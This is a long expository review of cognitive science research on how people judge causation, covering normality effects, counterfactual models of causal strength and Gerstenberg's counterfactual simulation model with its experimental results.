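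They tested this with the three-urn game in which all the balls were colored. The 356 participants rated the 5% and 95% draws about the same when judging each alone. But they preferred the pair of 50% and 95% to the pair of 5% and 50%, which should have seemed equally good if people simply added or averaged the parts. Calculated from priors alone, the correlation with winning is 0.95 for the preferred pair and only 0.16 for the other, because the player rarely wins that way.

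Across the pairs, the effect size model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.83, and the necessity-sufficiency model's at 0.80. Predictions made by averaging the ratings of the single draws correlated at −0.65. These correlations mean little because there were only three pairs, but participants' preference between the pairs is good evidence against simple adding.

In a second experiment, with 311 participants, the player won by drawing two purple balls or two orange ones, and in one round all four draws succeeded. Participants gave pairs of the same color an average rating of 7.02 and mixed pairs 4.90, a bigger difference than either formula predicts. People seem to group causes by the ways of winning that the rule allows, as well as by how closely the causes correlate with the outcome. When only the two purple draws had produced the win, 260 participants gave that pair the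 maximum rating, and adding an irrelevant orange draw lowered the rating, so participants did not simply prefer longer explanations.

The formulas predicted ratings poorly when the player lost. After four white balls, participants gave higher ratings to the less likely white balls, whereas both formulas give higher scores to the more likely ones. The correlations with average ratings were −0.38 for the effect size model and −0.42 for necessity-sufficiency. Konuk and colleagues suggest that people picture a loss as every draw failing, although one white ball of each color is enough to lose. They compare this with ordinary language, where "the boys didn't do their homework" usually means that none of them did.

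Adding this assumption raised the correlations to 0.82 and 0.87. The assumption is plausible, but it needs a test on new data because the researchers fitted its strength to the same ratings and had not preregistered the experiment.

### How people might do the calculation

Quillien and Lucas simulated 500,000 rounds of a game to obtain their model's predictions, which is more than anyone could imagine playing out. They describe what people compute and take no position on how people compute it. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues propose two ways people might get similar answers from limited sampling.

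The counterfactual mutation sampler and the exogenous sampler both favor possibilities close to what actually happened, because they assume a person stops sampling early. In the counterfactual mutation sampler, a person starts from what actually happened and moves step by step through other possible states of the situation. After enough steps, they would have visited each state in proportion to its prior probability, but a person who stops sooner has mostly visited states that resemble the starting point. The exogenous sampler applies the same process to background factors, such as a draft that keeps smoke away from a detector, and derives the events from them.

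To test these models, the researchers taught 47 students about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and either B or C can cause D. Each student made 56 judgments, including how likely one hormone would have been to be present if another had been absent, and to what extent D was present because of a particular hormone. The researchers also compared Lucas and Kemp's model, which has the parameter s, and a baseline that ignores what actually happened.

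| Model | Average correlation with a student's judgments | Students it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Kemp's model | 0.676 | 39.6% |
| Exogenous sampler | 0.675 | 29.2% |
| Counterfactual mutation sampler | 0.612 | 10.4% |
| Baseline | 0.566 | 20.8% |

The exogenous sampler therefore matches the leading model and also describes a process. All four models used correlation to predict the ratings of causes, so the experiment did not compare correlation with necessity-sufficiency.

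Individual students varied a good deal. For ratings of causes, the two best models correlated at about 0.95 with the group averages but only 0.73 with individual students' ratings. About a fifth of the students barely distinguished a question about a particular mouse from the same question about mice in general. The value of s also varies between experiments. It was 0.73 for Quillien and Lucas, 0.89 and 0.21 in the two experiments on pairs, and had a median of 0.26 among these students. If s must be chosen separately for each task, the effect size model can explain ratings more easily than it can predict them. A sampling account might eventually predict when the pull toward what happened should be strong, since people with less time should take fewer steps away from it. Rehder and colleagues note that the exogenous sampler makes predictions about time pressure and response times, but their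 experiment did not test these predictions.

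## Why normality matters: bias, wording or purpose

The formulas for causal strength explain normality's effect on causal ratings by assuming that people imagine normal events more readily than abnormal ones. Some researchers think instead that people want to blame wrongdoers and adjust their causal judgments to match. Others think that the word "caused" already implies blame. We have reason to discount the ratings if normality's effect is a bias, but not if it is a useful habit.

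### The rival explanations

According to the psychologist Mark Alicke, people react to a bad outcome by looking for someone to blame, and a person who broke a norm is the obvious candidate. Calling that person's action the cause helps to justify the blame, so the wish to blame distorts the causal judgment. This account predicts that people will rate someone as more of a cause if that person did wrong, and that norms won't affect these ratings when there is nobody to blame. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* cites an earlier study by Lagnado and Channon in which ratings of cause and blame were highly correlated and responded similarly to changes in the story. That fits Alicke's account, but it also fits the ordinary idea that people blame someone because they think that person was the cause.

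The psychologists Samland and Waldmann attribute the effect of norms to the wording of the question. "Caused" can refer to a mechanism or to accountability, and participants may take it to mean accountability when a story is about someone breaking a rule. Norms would then not change their beliefs about the mechanism, and the effect should disappear once the question is clearly about the mechanism. They report such a result in *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions*, where norms stopped influencing causal judgments when participants learned the causal information trial by trial. But repeated trials teach people what usually produces an outcome, so the participants may have been thinking about general causation rather than a single event.

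Sytsma, Livengood and Rose think participants understand the question. They propose that the ordinary concept of causation is itself partly normative, so that saying someone caused a problem is much like saying they are responsible for it. English usage gives this some support, since people often talk about causing accidents or delays but rarely about causing parties. In *The Responsibility Account*, Sytsma (2021) points out that the rival explanations differ in how widely they predict norm effects will occur. If causal ratings follow responsibility, breaking a rule should raise them, but merely doing something unusual should not.

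A pragmatic explanation, associated with the philosopher Julia Driver, holds that all the contributions are equally causes and differ only in how much they are worth mentioning. If only assistants may take pens, a listener learns what went wrong from hearing that the professor took one, but little from hearing that an assistant did. This explanation predicts that people will generally prefer to cite abnormal events as causes, whether or not a person is involved.

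Hitchcock, Knobe, Icard and others explain the effects by which alternatives people imagine. When something abnormal happens, people readily think of how things would normally have gone, but a normal event seldom prompts them to imagine an abnormal one. McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, applies this to the pen case. The professor broke a rule, so people imagine the professor leaving the pen and the assistant still taking one. A pen would then remain, so the professor's action made the difference. To judge the assistant, people still imagine the professor leaving the pen, but now the assistant doesn't take one either. A pen remains whether or not the assistant takes one, so the assistant doesn't seem to be a cause. This account predicts that norms should matter for objects as well as people, that the direction of the effect should depend on the causal structure, and that the normality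 of one event can change the rating of another.

McDonald argues that none of this would make causation itself depend on norms. The assistant's action did make a difference compared with a situation in which only the professor took a pen. Norms lead people to make one comparison rather than another, but both comparisons are true of the world.

### When breaking a rule lowers the rating

Abnormal deflation is a serious problem for the blame account. When one person was enough to set off the motion detector, participants rated Billy as less of a cause if he had broken a rule by entering. If they had wanted to blame him, or had read "caused" as "was accountable for", they should have rated him higher. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg note in *Inference From Explanation* that accounts of this kind leave open why people would blame the person who kept the rule. Deflation is awkward for the pragmatic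 account too, because a forbidden entry is surely more worth mentioning than a permitted one.

A defender could reply that accountability depends on what the wrongdoing changed. Billy's entry made no difference, since Suzy would have set off the detector anyway. That might explain why his misconduct doesn't raise his rating, but not why it lowers it, because his entry makes just as little difference when he has permission. Another reply is that people may hold frequent contributors more accountable because someone who does a thing regularly is better placed to foresee the result. This could explain some of the deflation from statistical norms, but it doesn't obviously apply to a broken rule.

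### Scenes with nobody to blame

The same reversal occurs with colliding balls, which nobody holds accountable. The experiments in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* went further by asking for judgments before there was an outcome to react to. In the first two, with 275 and 359 participants, two balls collided, a paddle moved or stayed still, and the video stopped before one of the balls reached a goal. Participants had read that one of these events was not supposed to happen. When they chose what would cause the ball to reach the goal, they picked an event more often if it broke the norm.

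The blame account could be extended to cover blame that people anticipate. People also see agency in simple moving shapes, and a paddle that is "supposed" to move sounds as though it has a duty. The fourth experiment therefore used statistical norms and varied how much the balls seemed like agents. For some of its 211 participants, the balls were human-controlled avatars with faces, while for others they were mechanical objects. Participants were more inclined to call the avatar's collision intentional, but normality affected their choice of cause to a similar extent in both groups. However, the avatars did not significantly raise ratings of the ball's responsibility, and this weakens the test because responsibility is what matters according to several of the rival accounts.

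Supporters of the blame, wording and responsibility accounts can also apply them only to people who break rules, and explain judgments about physical scenes some other way. They would then need two explanations for a reversal that looks much the same in both settings.

### An event that never touches the outcome

In the usual experiments, the event whose normality changes helps to produce the outcome. Abnormality might therefore just draw attention to an interaction that participants can already see. A test using double prevention avoids this problem. In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues returned to the story in which Mike knocks a bottle, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter bumps into Jack. They varied how normal it was for Jack to catch the bottle, though he never touches it in any version.

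Peter's action matters only because Jack would otherwise have saved the bottle. If people can easily imagine Jack catching it, they should consider many possibilities in which Peter's action makes a difference. If the catch seems far-fetched, they should mostly consider possibilities in which Jack plays no part and Peter's action makes no difference.

The first experiment had three versions. In two of them, Peter deliberately pushed Jack, who was either a skilled juggler within easy reach of the bottle or slow and badly placed. In the third, Jack was simply within reach and Peter bumped into him by accident. Each of the 626 participants in the analysis read one version and rated either Mike's or Peter's action.

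Readers may still have doubted that a slow, badly placed Jack would hold on to the bottle, even though the text always described him as just about to grasp it. The second experiment, with about 2,000 participants and five new stories, mostly avoids this problem. In one story, James is always tired after a morning of paperwork. He orders a coffee after lunch, which he does every day in one version and almost never in the other. The barista secretly gives him decaf, and he is tired all afternoon. Real coffee would have worked equally well in both versions, which differ only in how often he orders it.

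| Experiment | Event that could have prevented the outcome | Rating of the event that started it (Mike, paperwork) | Rating of the event that blocked prevention (Peter, barista) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary, and Peter's bump is an accident | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 1 | Normal | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Abnormal | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 2 | Normal | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Abnormal | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Mike's lead over Peter shrank from 0.27 to 0.09 when Jack's catch was normal, and the evidence for this change was strong. In the second experiment, when prevention was normal, the barista and the equivalent events in the other stories overtook the events that started the trouble. The evidence for this change was only moderate across the five stories combined. It was strong in three stories, moderate in another and weak in the lactose story. When prevention was abnormal, participants favored the starting event in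 one story and the blocking event in another, so the stories clearly differ in ways the researchers did not control.

Both formulas from the last section could reproduce the ratings, but O'Neill and colleagues inferred how normal each event was from those same ratings, separately for each story in the second experiment. For the necessity-sufficiency measure to fit the first experiment, people had to imagine Jack's attempt with a probability of 0.96 when it was normal and 0.93 when it was abnormal, which is almost no difference. The effect size model's values, 0.95 and 0.74, seem closer to the contrast the story was meant to convey.

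The barista behaves equally badly whether or not James usually drinks coffee, so a fixed wish to blame the barista can't explain the change. But people may think it is worse to deprive someone of a daily coffee than of an occasional one, and worse to push a skilled catcher than a clumsy one. The experiments didn't measure blame, so they can't rule this out. If this is right, though, blame depends on what the prevented action would probably have achieved, so the blame account would need much of the counterfactual reasoning it was supposed to replace.

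### Agents and objects in the same collision

A direct comparison of agents and objects has to keep the physics constant. The first experiment in *Causal Reasoning Across Agents and Objects* (Gonzalez, Gerstenberg and Phillips) did this with clips of one billiard ball hitting another, which then landed in a pocket or missed. In half of the clips, the first ball approached like an agent pursuing a goal, but the collision was identical. Participants rated those balls 87 out of 100 for animacy and the others 34, yet animacy had no detectable effect on causal ratings.

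The next experiment used a disjunctive structure, in which either of two balls was on course to knock down a tower of blocks by itself. One ball rolls toward the tower, the other hits it from behind along the same path, and the tower falls. The 210 participants all watched the same collision, but beforehand they saw the rear ball either bouncing around passively or chasing and playing with the other one. Those who had seen it play gave it a higher causal rating. They also agreed more that the tower would have stood without it (51 against 30), and this difference accounted for 11 points of the causal rating in a statistical analysis.

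If the question is taken literally, the tower would have fallen without the rear ball in both cases. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that participants instead considered what an agent could have done differently, such as knocking the other ball off course. That is plausible, but the analysis can't show which judgment came first. People who already held the playful ball responsible might have given higher answers to both questions.

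Their last experiment added norms. In the "immoral" version, a ball whose job was to guard a tower knocked the tower's builder into the tower. In the "irrational" version, a builder that wanted to protect its own tower knocked another ball into it. One group of 293 people gave causal ratings and another 294 judged the alternatives. People gave the immoral guard a higher causal rating than an inanimate ball, but rated the irrational builder about the same as an inanimate ball.

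This result is consistent with deflation, because the comparison was with an inanimate ball rather than a well-behaved guard. A guard doing its job would also have saved the tower, whereas the detector would still have gone off if Billy had stayed out of the room. But normal alternatives alone don't explain why the guard and the builder differed. Participants agreed to a similar extent for both that the tower would have stood if the ball had moved differently (71 and 63, compared with 35 for the inanimate ball). Gonzalez and colleagues think participants saw the builder as trying and failing to stop the other ball. If so, intention affected the ratings in a way that the question about alternatives did not capture, which is roughly what the blame and accountability accounts predict.

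The normal-alternatives account probably explains the basic pattern, since no other account handles deflation, physical scenes and double prevention together. Blame or accountability probably also affects causal judgments when people break moral rules. That would help explain the guard's high rating, and why two thefts raised causal ratings in the library story while two malfunctions in machines did not.

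### What the patterns could be good for

Knowing which alternatives people imagine doesn't settle whether they have good reason to imagine them. As McDonald explains, Hitchcock argues that singling out one event as the cause must serve some further purpose, because someone who knows how every event in a situation depends on the others can already explain what happened and predict what would happen after a change. He thinks that purpose is planning. People look for things they could change in pursuit of their goals, and norms limit which changes are open to them.

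Suppose ball A gets past its blocker 20% of the time and ball B 80% of the time. Kirfel and colleagues define the best intervention as the one that most changes the probability of the outcome.

| Structure | Ball | Chance of the outcome if it gets through | Chance if it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | A (20%) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| | B (80%) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Either enough | A (20%) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
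| | B (80%) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The best target is the abnormal event when the outcome needs both events and the normal event when either is enough, which matches people's choices. But the last column is the contrast from the previous section, which doesn't depend on an event's own normality. The result also depends on how "best" is defined. If the best intervention is whatever makes the outcome most likely, either ball works equally well in the disjunctive case, so this definition doesn't explain deflation.

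Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* gives a version that covers both producing and preventing an outcome. If a fire needs both dry leaves and a match, supplying the match is the better way to start it, because the leaves are usually there already. Removing either prevents the fire. If a common disease and a rare one can each kill, eliminating the common one is the better way to prevent deaths, while someone who wanted to cause a death could use either. So the event that people select as the cause is at least as good a target as the other, whatever the goal. This assumes that the interventions are equally easy, and Woodward notes that lightning is rare but hard to arrange.

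Planning can't fully explain causal judgments, because causal claims are also about the past. If a patient takes an effective drug but recovers independently of it, the drug did not cause the recovery, even if it would be a good intervention next time.

Another possible purpose is to find causes that would still produce their effects in other circumstances, since these are a better guide to future cases. Where dry leaves are common, a match will start a fire almost anywhere, while leaves won't start one without a match. This would explain why people prefer the match as the cause. It explains less about disjunctive structures, where each event is enough regardless of the other. Both events are then equally reliable, so something else must explain why people prefer the normal one.

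Woodward also discusses an idea from the psychologist Patricia Cheng, that people treat the question as one of attribution. A doctor who sees symptoms that either of two diseases could have produced should suspect the more common one, and similar reasoning would explain deflation. For conjunctive structures, people would have to ask instead what usually accounts for the absence of a fire. It is the lack of a match, so they would select the match. But participants in these experiments already know that both events occurred, so they have nothing to diagnose.

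### What an explanation tells a listener

Causal claims may also be useful because they let a speaker convey a lot in few words. Suppose Suzy had to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and she says she got in because she passed anatomy. A listener will probably guess that anatomy was the subject she expected to fail.

Kirfel and colleagues tested such inferences with the colliding balls and an animated version of the motion detector story. In their first experiment, the 154 participants in the analysis knew the causal structure and first chose an explanation themselves. In conjunctive cases, 89% named the abnormal event, compared with 32% in disjunctive ones. They then learned which event a fictional participant had named, and judged whether that event had been normal or abnormal. On a scale where 100 meant certainly abnormal, their judgments averaged 85 for conjunctive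 structures and 41 for disjunctive ones. The second figure is only slightly below the midpoint, so participants could infer much less from an explanation when either event was enough.

The second experiment, with 143 participants in the analysis, reversed the problem. Participants knew which event was abnormal and had to infer the structure. On a scale where 100 meant certainly conjunctive, they averaged 74 when Ben named the abnormal event and 27 when he named the normal one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows what they should have inferred if Ben chose as they did. In this experiment, 87% named the abnormal event in the conjunctive case and 33% in the disjunctive case. If both structures were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a conjunctive structure after Ben names the abnormal event is

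0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

which is close to the participants' answer. Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275 for the normal event, but the same rule gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. Participants therefore drew the right conclusion from a normal cause with less confidence than the evidence warranted.

These results show that listeners can use the pattern, but they don't explain why it exists. As Kirfel and colleagues acknowledge, listeners could infer just as much if everyone preferred normal causes in conjunctive cases and abnormal ones in disjunctive cases. Communication needs a shared pattern, but something else has to determine which one people share. That could be how well the pattern points to good interventions, particularly when the listener doesn't know the causal structure or can't easily work out what to change.

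The combination might also explain why inflation is stronger than deflation. In every causal structure, speakers have a reason to mention the abnormal event, because listeners would not assume it. That event is also the best target for intervention in conjunctive cases, but in disjunctive cases the aim of informing listeners conflicts with the aim of identifying the best target, which could weaken deflation. Driver's pragmatic account may therefore be right about one influence on causal claims, even though it can't explain deflation by itself.

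### Where the purposes come apart

Woodward concludes that these rationales fit much of the evidence, and uses them to explain some of it more simply. In the three-urn game where a player needed two colored balls, people rated the 50% draw highly. Woodward supposes that they consider the most likely way of winning, which is the 50% and 95% draws together, and then select the less likely of the two. When the 95% urn gave a black ball, the player could win only with the 5% and 50% draws, so the same rule selects the 5% draw, as participants did. This explanation needs no parameter for staying close to the actual world. But it only identifies the draw people rate highest, whereas Quillien and Lucas's model also predicts how the other draws compare.

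One result fits neither the intervention rationale nor the necessity-sufficiency measure. In one of Gerstenberg and Icard's animations, two balls were both needed to send a third through a gate, and participants saw both blocked. Either block alone was enough to cause the failure, so the failure had a disjunctive structure. On both accounts, participants should have selected the block that usually happens, but they chose each about half the time. Woodward suggests that they may have looked for a way to reproduce the failure, which either block would do. But the same reasoning implies that people would be indifferent between the causes of an ordinary disjunctive success, and they are not, so the explanation looks ad hoc. Adults in Ozdemir and Walker's study also did prefer the normal cause when a goal failed to happen.

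Woodward's most important case concerns malnutrition, which seldom kills by itself but leaves people vulnerable to many infections. Suppose that 30% of a population is malnourished, that each of ten infections independently affects 5% of people, and that anyone who is malnourished and infected dies. A malnourished person catches one of the infections and dies. The necessity-sufficiency measure gives that infection a causal strength of about 0.97 and malnutrition 0.82, because that infection is much rarer.

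For prevention, the order reverses, and malnutrition matters more than the infection. About 12.0% of this population would die. Eliminating the infection that killed this person would lower that figure only to 11.1%, because the other nine infections would remain, while eliminating malnutrition would lower it to zero. Malnutrition is also the more robust cause, because it would have led to death with any of the ten infections. Base rates alone don't identify the best intervention here, since the infections can replace one another.

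Woodward expects that many people would nevertheless name the infection, as coroners do on death certificates, while public health researchers might name malnutrition. If the goal is to prevent deaths, the infection is the wrong cause to select. Nobody seems to have tested this case, so the prediction about ordinary judgment is still a guess. The right answer also depends on who is asking. A doctor with an infected patient may need to treat the infection first, but a health ministry, or the designer of an AI system's impact measure, would be wrong to adopt the doctor's choice as a general rule.

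## The counterfactual simulation model

To compare malnutrition with an infection as causes of a death, we need to know who would have survived without each. Most of the experiments so far gave participants a rule that supplied this kind of information, but someone who watches two cars collide has to work it out. According to the counterfactual simulation model, people do this by mentally replaying the scene with a candidate cause removed or altered, and comparing the result with what they saw.

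*Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes three ingredients of such simulation. People need a mental model of how the scene works, which for moving objects may resemble a video game's physics engine. They need to intervene on that model, for instance by removing an object. They also need to simulate what would follow, with some error, because nobody can tell exactly where a ball would have gone.

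### One collision, step by step

Suppose two billiard balls, A and B, enter from the right. A hits B, and B goes through a gate in the left wall. To judge whether A caused this, the model works as follows:

1. Start from what happened, including the full path of each ball.
2. Remove A and leave everything else as it was.
3. Let B follow its actual path until the moment when A would have hit it. From then on, turn B by a small random angle at every time step, and record whether it goes through the gate.
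4. Repeat many times. The share of runs in which B misses is the probability that A made the difference.

If B misses in three runs out of four, the model is 75% certain that A caused B to go through.

The model is the but-for test with uncertainty added. Its intermediate values come from not knowing how the alternative would have turned out, whereas those from the formula 1/(N + 1) depend on how many other things would have to change.

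Researchers choose the standard deviation of the random angles to fit people's answers to the counterfactual question itself. In the first main experiment of *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021), the best value was 0.9 degrees. With that value, B went through the gate in 572 of 1,000 simulated runs of one close case. Across 18 clips, the simulations correlated at 0.96 with people's average answers. Without the random error, the model's only possible outputs were "certainly" and "certainly not", and the correlation fell to 0.86.

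Eye movements suggest that people run something like step 3. In an experiment that Gerstenberg describes, researchers tracked where participants looked as they watched similar clips. When participants had to say whether A caused the result, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements before the collision landed near the path B would have taken without A. When they only had to say how well B had hit or missed the gate, the share was 8%. The instructions for the causal question didn't mention alternatives.

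### Identical collisions, different alternatives

In a preliminary study, Gerstenberg and colleagues asked 41 people whether ball A had caused ball B to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so, and another 41 whether B would have gone through without A. The two groups' average answers correlated at 0.96 across 18 clips. But the visible motion also differed from clip to clip, so a theory based only on the forces between the balls might have explained the ratings equally well.

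The next experiment, with 82 participants, closed that gap. In some pairs of clips, the balls moved identically, but a brick stood where it would have blocked B's original path in one clip and out of the way in the other. Other pairs used a teleporter that would have carried B to the gate if it was on. The clips in each of these pairs differed only by a red cross, which showed that the teleporter was off. Participants rated the clips from −100 (A prevented B from going through the gate) to 100 (A caused B to go through).

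The large differences within these pairs went in the direction the model predicts. Whether B passed through the middle of the gate or barely squeezed in made little difference. Participants' average counterfactual answers correlated at 0.95 with their average causal ratings. Forces can't explain the teleporter's effect, since a teleporter that B never enters exerts no force on anything.

The correlation was 0.99 for participants who answered the counterfactual questions first and 0.92 for those who answered them second. The second group gave A somewhat more credit when B would have gone in anyway. They may have been less sure what would have happened without A, because they had not yet seen the feedback on the counterfactual questions, which showed the clip without A. Or they may have cared that A changed B's path, even if it didn't change the result.

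### Why hypotheticals do not suffice

The counterfactual question is whether, looking back, B would have gone through if A hadn't been there. The hypothetical question is whether, looking forward from an earlier moment, B would go through if A weren't there. Nothing else changes during the clips described above, so both questions have the same answer.

Gerstenberg (2022), in *What would have happened?*, separated the counterfactual question from the hypothetical one by adding a block in front of the gate that sometimes moved. Suppose the block slides away halfway through the clip. Someone who has seen only the beginning may expect B to hit the block, but someone who has seen the whole clip knows that the gate was clear by the time B would have arrived, so B would have gone in without A. In the experiments, causal judgments closely matched answers to the counterfactual question, while answers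 to the hypothetical one did not predict them.

This counts against using probabilities from before a single event to explain judgments about it, as several older measures of causal strength do. It also fits the finding that the effect size model works poorly unless it assumes that people favor possibilities close to what actually happened.

### More than one way to make a difference

Even when it allows for uncertainty, the but-for test fails to match people's judgments in scenes with several candidate causes. In one clip, ball B knocks ball A into a third ball, E, which rolls through the gate. Without A, B would probably have hit E and sent it through the gate. Participants still gave A an average responsibility rating of 59 out of 100, compared with 79 for B.

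Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore distinguish four aspects of causation. They describe the outcome in two ways. The coarse description records only whether E went through the gate, and the detailed one also records exactly when and where. For a candidate cause C, and given everything that actually happened, the aspects are:

- Whether = P(coarse outcome differs if we remove C)
- How = P(detailed outcome differs if we move C slightly)
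- Sufficient = P(coarse outcome differs if we remove C), in a scene without the other candidates
- Robust = P(coarse outcome differs if we remove C), in a scene where the other candidates start from slightly different positions

For the last two aspects, the simulation also checks that the actual outcome occurs when C is present. The "how" aspect is always 0 or 1, while the others can take any value from 0 to 1.

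The "how" test moves C slightly, instead of removing it, to detect whether force passed from C to E, directly or through other balls. In a double prevention clip, B knocks A out of the way just before A would have blocked E. If we move B slightly, it still knocks A out of the way and E's path stays exactly the same, so B affected whether E went through but not how.

Before any of these tests counts, C must pass a filter:

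D = P(detailed outcome differs if we remove C)

The rating is then

rating = a + D × (w₁ × whether + w₂ × how + w₃ × sufficient + w₄ × robust)

where a is a constant and the w's are weights. The filter counts the kind of slight difference that Lagnado and colleagues set aside for the siege. In this model, such a difference only makes something a candidate, and how large a cause it was also depends on the coarser tests.

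The second main experiment tested the model with 32 clips. The clips varied whether E would go through the gate in each of four situations: with both A and B, with only A, with only B and with neither. This gives 16 combinations, each used in two clips. Forty-one participants rated how responsible A and B each were for the result, on separate sliders from 0 to 100. A replication that asked about "caused" and "prevented" instead produced very similar ratings. Another 80 people answered counterfactual questions about the clips, and the researchers used their answers to set the amount of random error, now 2 degrees.

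| Model | Correlation with average ratings |
|---|---|
| Whether | 0.61 |
| Whether and how | 0.82 |
| Whether, how and sufficient | 0.87 |
| Heuristic model | 0.77 |

The heuristic model combines ten visible features, including the balls' speeds, contact with E, changes in direction and the transfer of force. The transfer of force had by far the largest weight, and it is the same variable as "how" in the counterfactual simulation model. So comparing the two models mostly tests whether the other counterfactual aspects predict people's judgments better than the other visible features do.

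In one clip, balls A and B both hit E, and E misses the gate, but B alone would have knocked it in. The heuristic model predicts responsibility ratings of 68 for B and 47 for A, so it assigns more responsibility for the miss to the ball that would have prevented it. Participants gave B 22 and A 71. The counterfactual model's predictions are closer to those ratings, at 36 for B and 62 for A.

Another clip supports the "how" aspect. E would have gone through the gate if A, B, or both had been missing, but both balls touched it on the way. Participants rated them 44 and 46, although neither was necessary or sufficient in the model's sense. A ball that touched nothing in a similar clip received a 5.

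### Either ball enough, or both needed

In two of the clips, E sits still in front of the gate, and A and B strike it at the same time from opposite sides, so it rolls through the middle. In the disjunctive clip, either ball alone would have sent E through. In the conjunctive clip, E would have missed if only one ball had struck it. The table gives the values for A, and those for B are almost identical.

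| | Either ball enough | Both balls needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter (D) | 1 | 1 |
| Whether | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| How | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Robust | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Rating predicted from whether | 31 | 69 |
| Rating predicted from whether and how | 46 | 72 |
| Rating predicted from whether, how and sufficient | 68 | 66 |
| Rating predicted by the heuristic model | 71 | 72 |
| Average rating | 76 | 76 |

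When either ball is enough, A passes the filter because E would have moved differently without it. The value for "whether" is almost zero, since B would have sent E through anyway. Two aspects keep A as a cause. Moving A slightly would have changed E's path, and A would have put E through the gate if B had been absent. With the fitted weights, A's rating is

11.0 + 29.0 × 0.01 + 25.3 × 1 + 32.0 × 0.99 ≈ 68

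When both balls are needed, A gains almost all of the "whether" term and loses almost all of the "sufficient" term:

11.0 + 29.0 × 0.88 + 25.3 × 1 + 32.0 × 0.12 ≈ 66

The small values for "sufficient" here, and the gap between 0.88 and 1, come from runs where the random error sends E into the gate.

Pivotality alone would halve A's rating in the disjunctive case, because N is 1 instead of 0. Participants made no such distinction, which is surprising because pivotality strongly affected judgments in the team games. People may treat physical contact as a contribution in its own right because it affects how the outcome happens, while a player's success in a separate task may have no comparable effect.

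These two clips are not especially good evidence for the model, though. The predictions match because "whether" and "sufficient" have similar weights, and the researchers fitted those weights to the same ratings. The heuristic model comes closer to both averages without using counterfactuals. The average of 76 is also misleading, because most participants gave each ball either 50 or 100. Those who answered 50 may have been dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between two equal contributors, which the model assumes people don't do.

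### Robust causes

The researchers dropped the model's fourth aspect, "robust", from these tests. It correlated with "whether" at 0.93 in the 32 clips, so they could not estimate its effect separately. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence. It counts an action as robust if the action would bring about the outcome under many different background conditions.

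In their first experiment, 102 people watched a player throw a dart that determined how many dice a computer would roll. The player won if the dice totaled at least six. The two outer rings earned one die, the two middle rings two and the two inner rings three, for winning chances of 1/6, 26/36 and 206/216. Among wins with exactly six points, participants rated the player as more responsible, and as more of a cause, when the dart had earned more dice. Landing one ring closer to the center made no difference if it earned no extra dice, so the ratings did not simply reflect accuracy. But more dice also meant a better chance of winning, which alone could explain the result.

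The next experiments kept the chance of success equal. Soccer players took free kicks either around the defenders or straight at them, hoping for a gap. Participants held players who curved the ball more responsible for a goal than equally successful players who shot at the wall. The effect was clear among 22 people who watched each player's earlier kicks. When participants read the success rates instead, the effect was not significant among 20 people and only just significant among 46. A curved free kick also looks more skillful than a straight one, even when the success rates are equal.

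An exam story avoided most of that problem. Equally able candidates take a test on one of two topics, and each has a 30% chance of passing without preparation. Studying both topics over three days raises the chance to 50% whichever comes up. Studying only one topic for three days raises it to 70% if that topic comes up and leaves it at 30% otherwise. If each topic is equally likely, both plans offer a 50% chance overall. With five days of study, candidates who study both topics have a 60% chance whichever comes up, while those who study only one have a 90% chance if it comes up and a 30% chance otherwise. In all the cases compared here, the candidate passed, and those who had studied one topic were lucky enough to get it.

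Twenty students gave candidates who had studied both topics an average responsibility of 69.8 for passing, and candidates who had studied one topic 52.8. In a second version, a manager overruled the computer and chose the topic. Responsibility ratings fell overall, with no clear change in the effect of robustness. (Everyone saw this version second, so the order may have contributed to the fall.)

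In the final experiment, half of the 60 students judged how responsible the candidate was for the result, and half judged how far the candidate's studying had caused it. Candidates who had studied both topics were again rated more responsible, but their studying was rated less causal, at 63.6 compared with 76.4 for candidates who had studied only one topic and been lucky.

The model's "whether" aspect can account for the causal ratings. If studying never makes anyone fail, the probability that a candidate who passed after three days on the right topic would have failed without studying is (0.7 − 0.3)/0.7, or 57%. For three days on both topics, it is (0.5 − 0.3)/0.5, or 40%. Grinfeld and colleagues explain the responsibility ratings by saying that people judging responsibility shift to what the candidate knew while preparing, and that, given this knowledge, passing depended less on luck if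 the candidate had covered both topics. Forward-looking questions may therefore matter for responsibility even though they don't predict causal judgments about collisions.

The results for failure make explanations based on robustness less convincing. Studying both topics makes the chance of failing just as stable as the chance of passing, so stability alone should not reduce responsibility for a failure. Yet participants judged candidates who had studied both topics less responsible for failing (46.9) than those who had studied only the wrong topic (67.2). Grinfeld and colleagues suggest that people judge robustness relative to the candidate's goal. A simpler explanation is that participants approved of sensible preparation and disapproved of gambling.

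### Agents who help or hinder

To apply the model to people, researchers have to replace the physics engine with a model of how people choose what to do. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg did this in *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*, using a small grid with walls and boxes. A red agent has ten time steps to reach a star. A blue agent wants either to help or to hinder the red agent, and only the blue agent can move boxes.

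To find blue's causal role, the model removes blue and lets red plan its own route 1,000 times, with a 10% chance of stalling at each step. The share of successful runs estimates how likely red was to succeed alone. The same planning model also works in reverse to infer blue's intention, by comparing how well blue's moves would serve each goal. Blue's responsibility is then

responsibility = a + b₁ × counterfactual + b₂ × intention

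where both terms take account of whether red succeeded or failed.

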